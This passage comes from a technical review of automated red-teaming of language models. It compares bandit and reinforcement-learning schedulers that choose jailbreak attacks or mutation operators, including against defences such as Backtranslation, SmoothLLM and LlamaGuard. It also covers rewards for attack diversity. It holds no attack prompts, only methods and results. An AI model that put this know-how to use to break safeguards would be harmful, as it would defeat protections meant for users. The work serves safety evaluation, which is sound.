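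A designer can share evidence among operators in the same family without a full contextual model. The method adds imaginary uses to each operator's record, as in the correction for AdversaBench's perfect scores, but assumes they succeed at the family's rate. With 20 imaginary uses, an operator that has failed in all five of its real uses gets an estimated success rate of 8% if its family succeeds 10% of the time, but only 1.6% if its family succeeds 2% of the time.

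Sankaran and McConky (2024), in *Rethinking Selection in Generational Genetic Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, use a related idea to choose parents. They note that UCB1 struggles as the number of options grows, and set the starting bounds of new candidates by their similarity to earlier ones. Their method found good solutions faster than traditional selection methods on two kinds of problem. This result only indirectly supports sharing evidence between prompt operators, because their similarity is harder to measure.

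### Recent use in program search

Researchers now use the same rules in searches where a language model writes and revises programs. These searches resemble prompt search because the operators are instructions to a language model and each trial is expensive. In *Directing to Diversify*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) search for heuristics that solve routing and packing problems. They use three operators: one makes a heuristic richer, one makes it simpler and one refines it slightly. An upper confidence bound rule chooses among them using average rewards from a sliding window, starting with any operator missing from the window. The rule's exploration bonus shrinks steadily over the run. If the best result stops improving for a set number of evaluations, the program clears the window and restores the full bonus.

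Over five runs on a vehicle-routing problem, choosing operators at random produced routes 4.7% longer than the full method's, a difference well beyond the variation between runs. On a knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the operator that makes heuristics richer lengthened the vehicle routes by 8.8%, so including that operator mattered more than the rule for choosing among operators.

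*TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper confidence bound rule to choose among five prompting strategies. Chen, Zhong and colleagues say the value of each strategy changes during the search, but their rule averages over the whole history. When strategies were chosen at random, tours of 50 cities were 5.9% longer than the optimum, compared with 4.8% for the full method. The full method also did better on every other problem and size in that comparison. These results are averages of three runs, with no measure of spread.

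It isn't clear that learning produced this gain. The reward is the relative improvement over the best solution so far, and that improvement is usually small. After 800 choices spread evenly over five strategies, the bonus in the published formula is still about 0.41, so an average improvement of 2% would have little effect on which strategy is chosen. Unless the program rescales the rewards, it uses the strategies almost in rotation, and a fixed rotation might have done as well.

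### Matching the rule to the search

With fewer than about 30 calls per operator, the sample is too small for any selection rule to rank operators individually. Random choice is then a reasonable default, or the team can group the operators into families and learn which family works.

With five to twenty operators and a few thousand calls, epsilon-greedy and capped Thompson sampling are the most practical choices. Epsilon-greedy is easier to check and guarantees each operator a minimum share of calls. Thompson sampling suits parallel queries and wastes fewer calls on operators that keep failing. The case against probability matching is strong because its weakness follows from its formula and appeared in both sets of simulations with graded rewards. The case against standard UCB1 is also strong when successes are rare, unless the designer reduces the bonus. The case for Thompson sampling over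 epsilon-greedy is weaker and rests mostly on calculations like those above.

If the target is stable and the best operator succeeds about 10% of the time, a memory of about 200 calls per operator is a sensible start. A target that changes gradually needs a shorter memory and a floor. When a team knows the date of an update, it should lower the weight of older results itself. The Page-Hinkley restart is best kept for searches with frequent, graded rewards. It clearly won only in that setting, and the evidence comes from simulation.

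Contextual rules make sense when a search has dozens of operators and a pilot shows that their ranking differs between kinds of behaviour. In prompt search, there is less evidence for contextual rules than for any of the other rules. A cautious designer would start with two or three groups of behaviours and add more only if the rankings still differ in fresh data.

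## Direct comparisons of learned and random scheduling in prompt search

Few red-teaming experiments change the scheduler while keeping the operators, the starting prompts and the query budget the same. In those that come close, learned schedulers sometimes succeed several times as often as random choice and sometimes do worse than a list sorted in advance.

### Learning against a ranking made in advance

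*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares ways of ordering a library of 30 complete attacks taken from published work. For each of 100 behaviours, the scheduler orders the attacks, and the program tries them in turn until one succeeds or five have failed. The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2.

The researchers also protected GPT-5.2 with three defences, one at a time. Backtranslation infers from the target's response what request would have produced it, which can expose a disguised request. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, because many attacks stop working when their wording changes. LlamaGuard is a separate model that classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe.

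The baseline is a static ranking, which sorts the attacks by how often they succeeded on 50 behaviours from another benchmark and uses that order every time. Its Success@1, the share of behaviours broken on the first attempt, is therefore the success rate of the top-ranked attack. Thompson sampling starts from the same historical rates but updates them after each behaviour. Its results are averages over five different orders of the behaviours.

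| Target | Success@1, static ranking | Success@1, Thompson sampling | Success@5, static ranking | Success@5, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92% | 86.2% | 99% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59% | 49.8% | 90% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 43.2% | 77% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12% | 25.4% | 62% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27% | 26.2% | 51% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3% | 5.4% | 19% | 25.4% |

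Thompson sampling lost on the two targets where the top-ranked attack already worked well. One likely reason is that it gave the historical record little weight. It started each attack at $a=5p+1$ and $b=5(1-p)+1$, where $p$ is the historical success rate, so a rate measured on 50 behaviours counted as only five trials. For an attack with a 90% historical rate, the random draws then have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 4 if all 50 trials had counted. Other attacks often got higher draws, and on DeepSeek this meant passing over an attack that worked 92% of the time. A heavier prior would probably have avoided most of this loss, but the scheduler would then have adapted more slowly when a defence made the old rates wrong.

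Backtranslation made the historical ranking of attacks inaccurate. It cut the top attack's success rate from 36% to 12%, and Thompson sampling found better attacks to start with. By the fifth attempt, however, the two schedulers had broken almost the same number of behaviours. Thompson sampling found the successes sooner, which reduced the average number of attempts per behaviour from 3.39 to 3.21, or 5%. It found more successes only with the other two defences. With LlamaGuard, the attack historically ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the attack ranked seventh became the best.

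Most of these differences are small for a test on 100 behaviours. If the two schedulers had been tested on separate samples, the 13-point difference on first attempts with Backtranslation would be about two and a half standard errors, while the 7-point gain on undefended GPT-5.2 and the 9-point loss on Gemma would each be little more than one. This calculation somewhat overstates the noise, because both schedulers were tested on the same behaviours.

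The order of the behaviours also matters, because early results influence later choices. Thompson sampling's Success@5 varied by 2 to 8 points across the five orders, depending on the target and defence. With SmoothLLM the range was 8 points, twice the average gain. A team that ran only one order could easily have measured a much larger or smaller benefit.

### What the random order shows

All of these schedulers start with the historical record, so none of them is a random baseline. In another test on the undefended targets, the researchers removed the record. The static ranking then became a random order, and Thompson sampling had to learn without prior data.

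| Target | Random order: Success@1, @3, @5 | Thompson sampling: Success@1, @3, @5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15%, 72%, 83% | 78%, 93%, 96% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18%, 62%, 74% | 47%, 76%, 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5%, 10%, 19% | 40%, 59%, 64% |

Thompson sampling's first attempts on GPT-5.2 succeeded eight times as often as the random order's. The researchers do not report whether they drew a new random order for each behaviour or one order for all of them, and the comparison means something different in each case.

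It is much more likely that all 100 behaviours shared one order of attacks than that each had its own. If each had its own order, every position would hold an average attack, so the second and third attempts would each add no more successes than the first. Success@3 could then be at most about three times Success@1, or 45% on DeepSeek. The actual figure was 72%, too high for chance to be a plausible explanation. Success@3 was also more than three times Success@1 on Gemma. On DeepSeek, a weak attack probably happened to come first, with a strong one soon after.

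The 5% on GPT-5.2 is then the success rate of whichever attack was first on the list. Another draw might have put an attack with a 40% success rate there. So the test shows that Thompson sampling beat one particular list by a wide margin, but not how far it would beat random choice on average. The Thompson results probably come from a single run too, because every figure in this test is a whole number, and averages over five orders would usually include fractions. A spread of several points between runs could explain the 6-point gap on Gemma, but not the 45-point gap at five attempts on GPT-5.2.

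The comparison with the historical ranking, which took 1,500 attempts to build (30 attacks on 50 behaviours), is more reliable. With no history, Thompson sampling succeeded on 40% of first attempts on GPT-5.2, slightly more than the ranking's 36%. It trailed the ranking by 12 percentage points on Gemma and 14 on DeepSeek, and by 13 on GPT-5.2 at five attempts.

This is a good result for a scheduler that made at most 500 attempts, or fewer than 17 per attack, and it was possible because the best attacks succeeded so often. By the standard formula, telling a 5% success rate from a 40% one takes about 18 calls per attack, while telling 2% from 10% takes 130. Thirty calls per operator may therefore be more than enough on a compliant target but far too few on a robust one.

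### Reading the request before choosing

The same researchers tested a scheduler that does not learn from outcomes. For each behaviour, GPT-4o reads the request, a description of the target, the historical rates and a short account of how each attack works, and ranks all 30 attacks. It is told to put attacks that work in different ways near the top.

Against the Backtranslation defence, this selector succeeded on 31% of first attempts, compared with 25.4% for Thompson sampling and 12% for the static ranking. A likely explanation is that it chose different attacks for different requests and so depended less on the one attack that the defence had weakened. It can't have picked attacks to suit the defence, because its instructions did not mention it.

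A fourth scheduler combines the selector with feedback. An attack that the selector puts in position $j$ of 30, with $s$ successes and $f$ failures so far, gets the score

$$(31-j)+\ln\frac{1+s}{1+f}.$$

This scheduler performed best with LlamaGuard, where it broke 14% of behaviours on the first attempt and 34.6% within five. It was also very stable, as Success@5 varied by at most 2 points across the orders. Feedback changes the ranking very little under its formula, which helps to explain the stability. Even 100 failures in a row lower an attack's score by only 4.6, which moves it down fewer than five places in the list.

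That stability is a disadvantage when the selector is wrong. In the test without historical rates, the selector alone succeeded on 47% of first attempts on DeepSeek. Adding feedback left this at 47%, although Thompson sampling reached 78% using only the outcomes. Feedback moves an attack with a 78% success rate up only about one place, so the attack can't reach the top from third or fourth. Multiplying the feedback term by five or ten would be an obvious change to try.

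The selector also adds to the cost. It used about 11,900 tokens per behaviour on undefended GPT-5.2, while the attacks used between 2,400 and 3,500. About 90% of the selector's input came from a cache, because the attack descriptions stay the same across behaviours. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the selector costs as much as about 2,300 ordinary tokens. With feedback, it saved about 1,100 attack tokens compared with the static ranking, so it cost more than it saved on this target. Thompson sampling saved just as many without a selector. With LlamaGuard, the selector with feedback saved about 2,600 tokens, which roughly covered its cost, and it broke 35 behaviours, compared with 19 for the static ranking.

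### A long trial period before the test

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) compared several bandits with a random baseline on 15 open-weight models. For each request, the baseline drew one of 70 fixed attacks with equal probability. Each bandit trained on 9,036 harmful requests, with one attack per request, then stopped learning and was tested on 1,239 new requests.

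Thompson sampling beat random choice by 37 points on average, and EXP3, a bandit designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily, beat random choice by about 27. The advantage was especially clear on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of requests. An attack that was among the best on other models succeeded on only 6% there, so choosing attacks by their ranking on another model would have worked badly.

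The random arm had no practice phase, however, so the learned arms made more than eight times as many calls in total. Practice gave each attack an average of about 129 trials. When Shukla and colleagues removed this phase and had the bandits learn during the test itself, each attack received fewer than 18 trials, and the bandits' success rates dropped significantly. A long practice phase can be worth the extra calls for a red team that will test the same target many times, but the result without practice is the relevant one for a team with a few thousand queries in total.

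A team with 9,036 queries for practice doesn't need a bandit. It could try all 70 attacks on the same 129 requests and then use the one that succeeds most often. Shukla and colleagues report results for this method only on requests they had ordered so that it would pick a poor attack. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack that did best on the first 129 requests was one that encodes the text. It then succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. Shuffling the requests would normally prevent this, since an attack with a true success rate near 5% has practically no chance of beating one near 67% on a random sample of 129. The experiment shows that bandits are safer when somebody controls the order of the requests, which is uncommon in red teaming.

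Shukla and colleagues also tested contextual bandits, which used a numerical representation of each request to choose an attack, and these did worse than Thompson sampling. In one variant, the bandits were trained on five subject areas, such as finance and healthcare, and tested on the sixth. Thompson sampling averaged 84.6%, while the three contextual bandits averaged 69.7%, 54.1% and 47.2%, even with 9,036 examples. Shukla and colleagues suspect an interaction between the representations and the models that predict success from them, but they did not find the cause.

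The targets also answered about 44% of the test requests with no attack applied, so rewards came often enough for a bandit to learn quickly.

### When the scheduler also chooses the request

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, reported success rates up to five times those of random choice. They started from WildTeaming, an earlier program that draws a harmful request and one or more tactics at random from large collections and asks a language model to write an attack that combines them. A tactic is a short description of an approach, such as a fictional setting or a role to play. The collections hold about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics, or more than 670 million possible pairs.

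Keeping a separate record for each pair of request and tactic would be of little use, because a scheduler would almost never see the same pair twice. Zymet and colleagues instead represent each request and tactic by ten numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A small neural network with 2,201 weights uses the resulting 20 numbers to predict whether a pair will succeed. On each trial, the program draws 500 pairs at random, picks one by Thompson sampling from the network's predictions, and updates the network with the outcome. After a success, the program blocks that exact pair, so it has to pick similar ones instead.

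The experiment used 10,000 trials against each of three targets to compare random combination with a cautious version of the bandit, which explores a lot, and an aggressive version, which explores less. The results for Llama-3-70B follow.

| | Random combination | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
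| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive bandit produced five times as many successes as random combination but broke only 22% more requests, averaging more than four successes per broken request. The cautious bandit had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but broke more requests than either alternative, with almost no increase in similarity. The pattern was the same on the other two targets, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. For a red team that wants to know how many requests get through, the cautious bandit did better despite its lower success rate.

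The aggressive bandit's attacks also became more alike during the run. On Mistral-7B, their average similarity rose from 0.258 among the first 500 successes to 0.417 near the end, while the cautious version's stayed between 0.26 and 0.29. Combining three tactics instead of using one limited the repetition. On Llama-3.3-70B, an aggressive bandit had 3,711 successes with three tactics and 5,579 with one, but it succeeded on 2,725 different requests with three and 1,900 with one.

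The bandit chose the requests as well as the tactics, so these success rates do not measure operator scheduling alone. Suppose a fifth of all requests succeed 40% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, whatever the tactic. Combining requests and tactics at random would then succeed on 8.8% of attempts, the same as in the experiment. A scheduler that found the easy fifth would reach 40% without learning anything about tactics.

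Much of the gain seems to have come about in this way. The aggressive bandit's 4,500 successes on Llama-3-70B used 2,933 different tactics but only 1,052 different requests, even though it had almost four times as many requests as tactics to choose from. It therefore concentrated much more on particular requests than on particular tactics. Zymet and colleagues likewise conclude that the targets' safeguards depend more on the kind of request than on the kind of tactic. Many of the successes concerned health. In one published example, the target's response supports the claim that exercise can replace therapy, which is poor advice but much less serious than many of the failures a red team looks for.

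A test on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours, came closer to isolating the choice of tactic. The bandit had to keep the given behaviour and could choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts. It elicited every behaviour from Mistral-7B and 93.4% of them from Llama-3-70B. The next-best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 97.6% and 67.2%, but those figures come from the paper that introduced it. AutoDAN-Turbo also develops its tactics from scratch instead of starting with thousands of existing ones.

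This test had no random baseline, and random choice could do very well with 150 attempts per behaviour. If each attempt had a 1.8% chance of success on every behaviour, 150 attempts would break about 93% of behaviours ($1-0.982^{150}$). Real behaviours differ in difficulty, so reaching 93% would require a higher average success rate. But random combination succeeded on 8.8% of attempts against the same target in the main experiment, so it may have come close to the bandit's score here.

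### Does the learning carry over to another target?

Zymet and colleagues also trained bandits on one model and used them on another without further learning. Bandits trained on Mistral-7B succeeded on 18.4% (cautious) and 25.4% (aggressive) of attempts on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random combination. Bandits trained on Llama-3-70B succeeded on 31.2% (cautious) and 55.5% (aggressive) of attempts on Mistral-7B, compared with 25.2% for random combination.

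The cautious bandit trained on Mistral-7B did better on Llama-3-70B than the one trained there directly, which scored 15.5%. But the 15.5% includes early trials, before the direct bandit had learned anything, while the transferred bandit had already trained for 10,000 trials. A fair comparison would use the last few thousand trials of the direct run. The easy requests are also probably much the same on both models, so the gain from choosing them would carry over even if nothing learned about tactics did.

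Llama-Guard-2 was also the judge throughout, so any errors that a bandit learned to exploit on one target would earn rewards on the next. With random combination on Llama-3-70B, a false-positive rate of 3% would have produced about 280 of the 876 recorded successes. A bandit that found the kinds of request behind those errors would appear more successful than it was. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have made errors in both directions. Labelling 100 successes from each arm by hand would have shown whether the aggressive bandit had a larger share of false positives.

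Transfer looked even better in Shukla and colleagues' experiments, where the scheduler chose only the attack. EXP3 weights learned on Gemma-3-12B achieved an 87% success rate on the 27-billion-parameter version, 2 points below weights learned directly on that model. But a policy learned on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on only 21% of requests in a small trial on Grok, a commercial model with its own filters. Rankings transfer much more easily between related models than to a target with an added defence, which is consistent with the historical ranking's failure on GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard.

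### Swapping the scheduler inside a mutation search

Learning which operator to use might help more in a search that keeps successful templates and changes them further than in one that picks among fixed attacks or tactics, because a good choice can improve results several steps later. The clearest test is Goel and colleagues' study of TurboFuzzLLM. They removed one part of the program at a time and gave each version 4,000 queries to elicit 200 behaviours from GPT-4o.

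| Version | Behaviours broken |
|---|---|
| Full program | 98% |
| Random choice of operator | 75% |
| GPTFuzzer's tree search for choosing templates | 72% |
| Both of these changes | 76% |
| Without the five new operators | 54% |
| Without early exit from failing templates | 31% |

Replacing Q-learning with random choice lowered the success rate by 23 points, which would make the scheduler very valuable. The average number of queries per broken behaviour also rose, from 20.3 to 26.5, but this is not separate evidence. Both versions used nearly all of their 4,000 queries, so the average is just the budget divided by the number of successes.

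The 23-point difference is hard to trust because of what happened when both learners were replaced. If they contributed separately, the success rate should have fallen to about 55%, but it was 76%, slightly higher than with either replacement alone. Each learner may help only when the other is present, or results may vary by 20 points from run to run and the full program had a good run. Goel and colleagues report only one result for each version, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

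Large variation between runs would not be surprising. The best single template from the full program's run on GPT-4o later worked on 69% of a fresh set of questions. A run that finds such a template early will do well with any scheduler, and one that misses it will struggle, so results on the 200 behaviours are not independent of each other. Q-learning also seems unlikely to have learned so much, because the budget allows so few choices of operator for such a large table.

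The rule for giving up on a template mattered far more than the scheduler. Without it, the program tests every new template on all the remaining questions, even when the template is doing badly, and runs out of queries after a few dozen templates. The rule needs no learning, and it helps random scheduling as much as learned scheduling.

*When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier program, RLbreaker, that uses deep reinforcement learning to choose among five operators taken from GPTFuzzer. A trained network takes a numerical representation of the current prompt as input and selects the next operator. The reward is the similarity between the target's response and an answer from a model with no safety training. On Llama-2-70B, RLbreaker succeeded on 52.5% of questions and GPTFuzzer on 15.0%, but the two programs also differ in their rewards and in how they choose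 starting prompts.

Chen and colleagues replaced the trained network with random choice and report a notable drop in success. However, they applied the random version directly to the test questions, while the trained version went through a training phase first. That phase also produces new prompts, which the full program uses as starting points in the test. If the random version didn't use those prompts, part of the drop came from worse starting points.

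They also give a theoretical argument for guided search. On a grid of $n^2$ cells, checking each cell in turn finds the target within $n^2$ steps, whereas drawing cells at random needs about $3n^2$ steps to find it with 95% probability. But checking cells in turn involves no learning and is faster because it never repeats a cell. A random search that skipped visited cells would also need at most $n^2$ steps.

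*Proteus* (Zhou, 2026) reports a much larger gap, with 28.6% for random changes to AI agents' add-on skills and 85.0% for adaptive changes. However, the adaptive version also had detailed feedback, planning and tools that the random version lacked.

### When learning won, tied and lost

Learned scheduling did best where the attacks differed widely, successes were common enough to show which attacks were good, and no up-to-date ranking of them existed. Both experiments with fixed libraries support this, despite the flaws in their random arms. Thompson sampling nearly matched a ranking that took at least three times as many attempts to produce, so the advantage of learning on an unfamiliar target is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

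When the red team had a ranking from the same target and the target had no new defence, the effect of learning ranged from a moderate gain to a moderate loss. The losses came from exploring alternatives to an attack that already worked most of the time. Contextual bandits performed worse than simpler ones in the one experiment that compared them directly. The neural bandit of Zymet and colleagues clearly learned from context, but it could also choose easier requests.

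The number of attempts per behaviour also affects how much scheduling can help. If four of the 30 attacks work on a given behaviour and the program can try five, a random order includes a working attack about 54% of the time, while a good ranking nearly always does. With 15 attempts, a random order includes one 95% of the time. Scheduling therefore matters most when attempts are scarce, but a scheduler then has the least evidence to learn from. A ranking from an earlier pilot avoids this problem as long as the target and its defences haven't changed.

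The evidence is weaker for searches that keep rewriting prompts. Learned scheduling did better in TurboFuzzLLM, but that result comes from one run per version against one target. None of these experiments compared learned and random operator choice over several runs of a rewriting search with everything else held fixed. Until one does, a red team building such a search has better reason to work on abandoning bad templates early and adding operators than on the scheduler.

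## Keeping the search from narrowing to a few weaknesses

Suppose a red team has two operators. Operator A succeeds in 10% of calls, always through the same weakness in the target. Operator B succeeds in only 2% of calls, but each success exposes a new weakness. Over 1,000 calls, random choice gives each operator 500. A produces 50 successes through one weakness and B produces 10 successes through 10 others, for a total of 60 successes and 11 weaknesses. A scheduler that has learned to give A 95% of the calls gets 95 successes from A and one from B, for a total of 96 successes and two weaknesses. The success rate rises from 6% to 9.6%, but the team finds nine fewer weaknesses.

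The learning worked correctly here, because the reward counts successes and A produces more of them. Moving 50 calls from A to B would lose five repeats and gain one new weakness. A reward that counts only successes would fall by four, with no extra credit for finding a new weakness.

In practice B would also start to find the same weaknesses again. If its successes fell at random among 20 weaknesses, the first ten successes would expose about eight of them and the next ten about five more. Each new weakness therefore takes more successes to find as the search goes on.

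### Measuring operators, prompts and failures separately

A search can narrow in the operators it uses, the prompts it keeps or the failures it finds. Each needs its own measure, because any of them can narrow while the others stay broad.

For operators, the usual measure is entropy. If operator $i$ gets a share $p_i$ of the calls,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

and $e^H$ can be read as the effective number of operators in use. It is 2 under random choice in the example and about 1.2 when A gets 95% of the calls. But a scheduler that used only B would have the lowest possible value, 1, and would find 20 weaknesses, compared with 11 under random choice. In the other direction, five operators that all reword the prompt could have an effective number of 5 and exploit a single weakness. Low entropy is a reason to look at the failures, and high entropy is no reason to stop looking.

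For prompts, researchers mostly use the average similarity between pairs. They compute it from embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, or with Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a prompt shares with the others. These averages can change little even when the variety of prompts changes a lot. If successful prompts fall into groups of equal size, with a similarity of 1 within a group and 0.2 between groups, the average is 0.28 with ten groups and 0.22 with fifty, a difference that a team could easily overlook.

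Prompts can also differ without leading to different failures. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that an attacker model could raise its diversity score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text, so they penalised length. *T-MAP* (2026), a study of agents that use tools such as email and file systems, compared four simpler search methods with its own. All four had an average prompt similarity of 0.52, but the number of distinct tool sequences they used to carry out a harmful task ranged from 1.2 to 12.8 per environment.

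Counting failure clusters over time comes closest to what a red team wants to know, but the count depends heavily on how the team forms the clusters. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped the same 3,139 prompts in four ways by combining two similarity measures with two grouping rules. One measure is based on embeddings, and the other on a model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. One rule compares every prompt with the leading member of a group. The other rule links neighbouring prompts, so a chain of small steps can put two quite different prompts in one group.

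| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Groups | Prompts left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Group leader | 356 | 30% |
| Embeddings | Linked neighbours | 167 | 25% |
| Implication | Group leader | 463 | 50% |
| Implication | Linked neighbours | 10 | 39% |

All four versions used the same similarity threshold, yet a team could report ten weaknesses or 463 from the same data, depending on which version it used. The version with ten groups put 96% of the grouped prompts in one group, and about 81% of the grouped prompts were off topic for their group.

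These groups also describe how the prompts are worded, not how the target failed. Clustering the target's responses, or an agent's actions as in *T-MAP*, reflects the failure more directly. The strictest criterion is that two attacks share a weakness if one repair stops both, but few teams can repair the target during a search.

The judge's false positives also inflate the count. With a 2% false-positive rate, 1,000 calls produce about 20 of them, and if each looks different, they form 20 false clusters, twice the number of real ones B finds under random choice. Someone should therefore read at least one example from every new cluster. After that, the most useful record is a plot of new clusters per hundred calls alongside the success rate. If the number of new clusters per hundred calls falls toward zero and the success rate does not, coverage has collapsed.

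### Floors, blocks and shrinking rewards

The simplest remedies change the scheduler. The next table shows their effects on operators A and B over 1,000 calls. It assumes that the scheduler is given both success rates and always uses the operator with the higher expected reward, except when the floor requires the other one.

| Rule | Successes | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% floor for B | 96 | 2 |
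| 20% floor for B | 84 | 5 |
| $n$th success in a cluster earns $1/\sqrt n$ | 39 | 16 |
| $n$th success in a cluster earns $1/n$ | 23 | 20 |
| No reward after a cluster's first success | 21 | 21 |

A probability floor takes little compute and needs no clustering, but it only keeps every operator in use and doesn't ensure that they find different weaknesses. If operator B's successes exploited the same weakness as operator A's, a floor would lower the success rate without uncovering any new weaknesses.

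Blocking repeats gives the most clusters and the lowest success rate. Its effectiveness depends on how well the program recognises a repeat. Zymet and colleagues blocked only exact repeats, and their aggressive bandit's attacks still grew more alike. Goel and colleagues' stricter rule drops a question once it has been broken. This spreads the search over questions but not over weaknesses, since one template could break every question.

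Rewards that shrink as a cluster fills are a compromise. With $1/n$, A's fifth success is worth 0.2, so a call to A is worth 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the same as a call to B. The scheduler should therefore switch after four successes, or about 40 calls. A scheduler that averages A's whole history would not switch until about 18 successes, because the larger early rewards keep the average up. With shrinking rewards, then, the scheduler needs a short memory, but the low success rates in prompt search favour a long one. The scheduler can avoid this conflict by recording success rates and cluster sizes separately and combining them only when it chooses an operator.

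The clusters must also be about the right size. If they are too small, every paraphrase of A's attack opens a new cluster and earns the full reward. If they are too large, an attack that finds a new weakness is grouped with earlier attacks and earns as little as a repeat.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker model without using explicit clusters. It subtracts a penalty of $e^{kx}-1$ from the attacker's reward, where $x$ is a new prompt's average similarity to the pool of past successes and $k=\ln(11/6)$. The penalty is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1. Because $x$ is an average, the penalty for repeating an attack depends on how much of the pool that attack already fills. In a pool of ten equal groups like those above, an exact repeat has an average similarity of 0.28 and a penalty of 0.18. If its group makes up 90% of the pool, the penalty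 is 0.75. The published formulas insert the negative of the similarity, which would reward repetition, so anyone copying the method should check the sign.

### Paying the attacker for novelty

The collapse is at its worst when a red team trains a language model to write the attacks, because the model soon repeats the few prompts that have worked, as it did in PISmith. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty. Their attacker maximised

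$$R(y)+\lambda_1B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{meaning}}(x)+\lambda_3B_{\text{random}}(x)-\beta D(x).$$

Here $R(y)$ is the toxicity of the target's response. $B_{\text{words}}$ and $B_{\text{meaning}}$ are higher when a prompt is less similar to the prompts written earlier in training. Self-BLEU measures similarity for $B_{\text{words}}$, and embeddings measure it for $B_{\text{meaning}}$. $B_{\text{random}}$ rewards the model for unpredictable output, and $D$ penalises it for drifting from ordinary language.

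The attacker was GPT-2, a very small model with 137 million parameters. When the target was another GPT-2 that continued film reviews, the novelty rewards made the prompts clearly more diverse without lowering the share of toxic responses. On two targets trained to follow instructions, they raised both diversity and the share of toxic responses. Simpler methods worked less well. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased diversity far less than the novelty rewards did. A heavier penalty for drifting increased diversity but reduced success. Randomness alone helped little because a model can vary its output and still return to the same few attacks, whereas the novelty rewards depend on a record of what it has already tried.

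The same method found 196 prompts for which the judge rated Llama-2-7B-Chat's response as toxic. The four examples in the main text all look like false positives. In one, the response is that becoming a doctor is not realistic because the user is a language model, and the judge gives this a 94% probability of being toxic. A novelty reward may encourage such errors, since unusual prompts get unusual responses, and a judge is probably least reliable on those.

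Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights of the novelty terms need tuning. The effect of these terms may also fade. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage diversity less as training continues, likely because one more repeat barely changes the average of a record that already holds thousands of prompts.

### OpenAI's separation of goals from styles

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model write a large, varied list of attack goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker to achieve the goals, rewarding it for success, for staying close to an example of the assigned goal, and for differing from its own earlier attempts at that goal.

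The last reward compares only the style of the attacks. Let $\phi(p)$ be the embedding of attack $p$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions in which the goals differ from one another. Subtracting that part leaves the style, and attempt $T$ earns

$$1-\max_{t<T}\text{sim}\big(\phi(p_t)-P\phi(p_t),\ \phi(p_T)-P\phi(p_T)\big).$$

Using the maximum is stricter than using an average, because one close match among the earlier attempts is enough to remove the reward. Beutel and colleagues also multiplied the rewards instead of adding them, so the attacker could not make up for an attack's failure by making it different.

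The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and success was measured with OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The diversity scores are based on embedding similarity, and a higher score means more diversity.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
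| With goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Rewarded for differing in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training for success alone removed almost all the diversity. The full method recovered more than half of it but lowered the success rate by 17 points, and that rate varied by about 13 points between the three attackers the team trained. With novelty rewards, the success rate varied by 42 points, so the 69% figure is very uncertain. That attacker's attacks also looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though its diversity score was four times that of the attacker trained for success only.

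In a less prominent result, Beutel and colleagues counted only responses that met the assigned goal. The success rate was then 15% for the attacker with goals and examples, and 3% for the versions also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier and ignored their goals. The long list of goals therefore added much less breadth than its length suggests, which limits what the table can show.

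In a second experiment on prompt injection, the attacker could succeed only by meeting its assigned goal. The full method reached a 35% success rate with a diversity of 0.20, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23. Assigning varied goals kept the search broad when the attacker was rewarded only for meeting them. A designer of an operator search can apply the same principle without training anything, by giving each behaviour its own judge criterion and giving no credit for other kinds of failure.

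### Archives that keep the best attack of each kind

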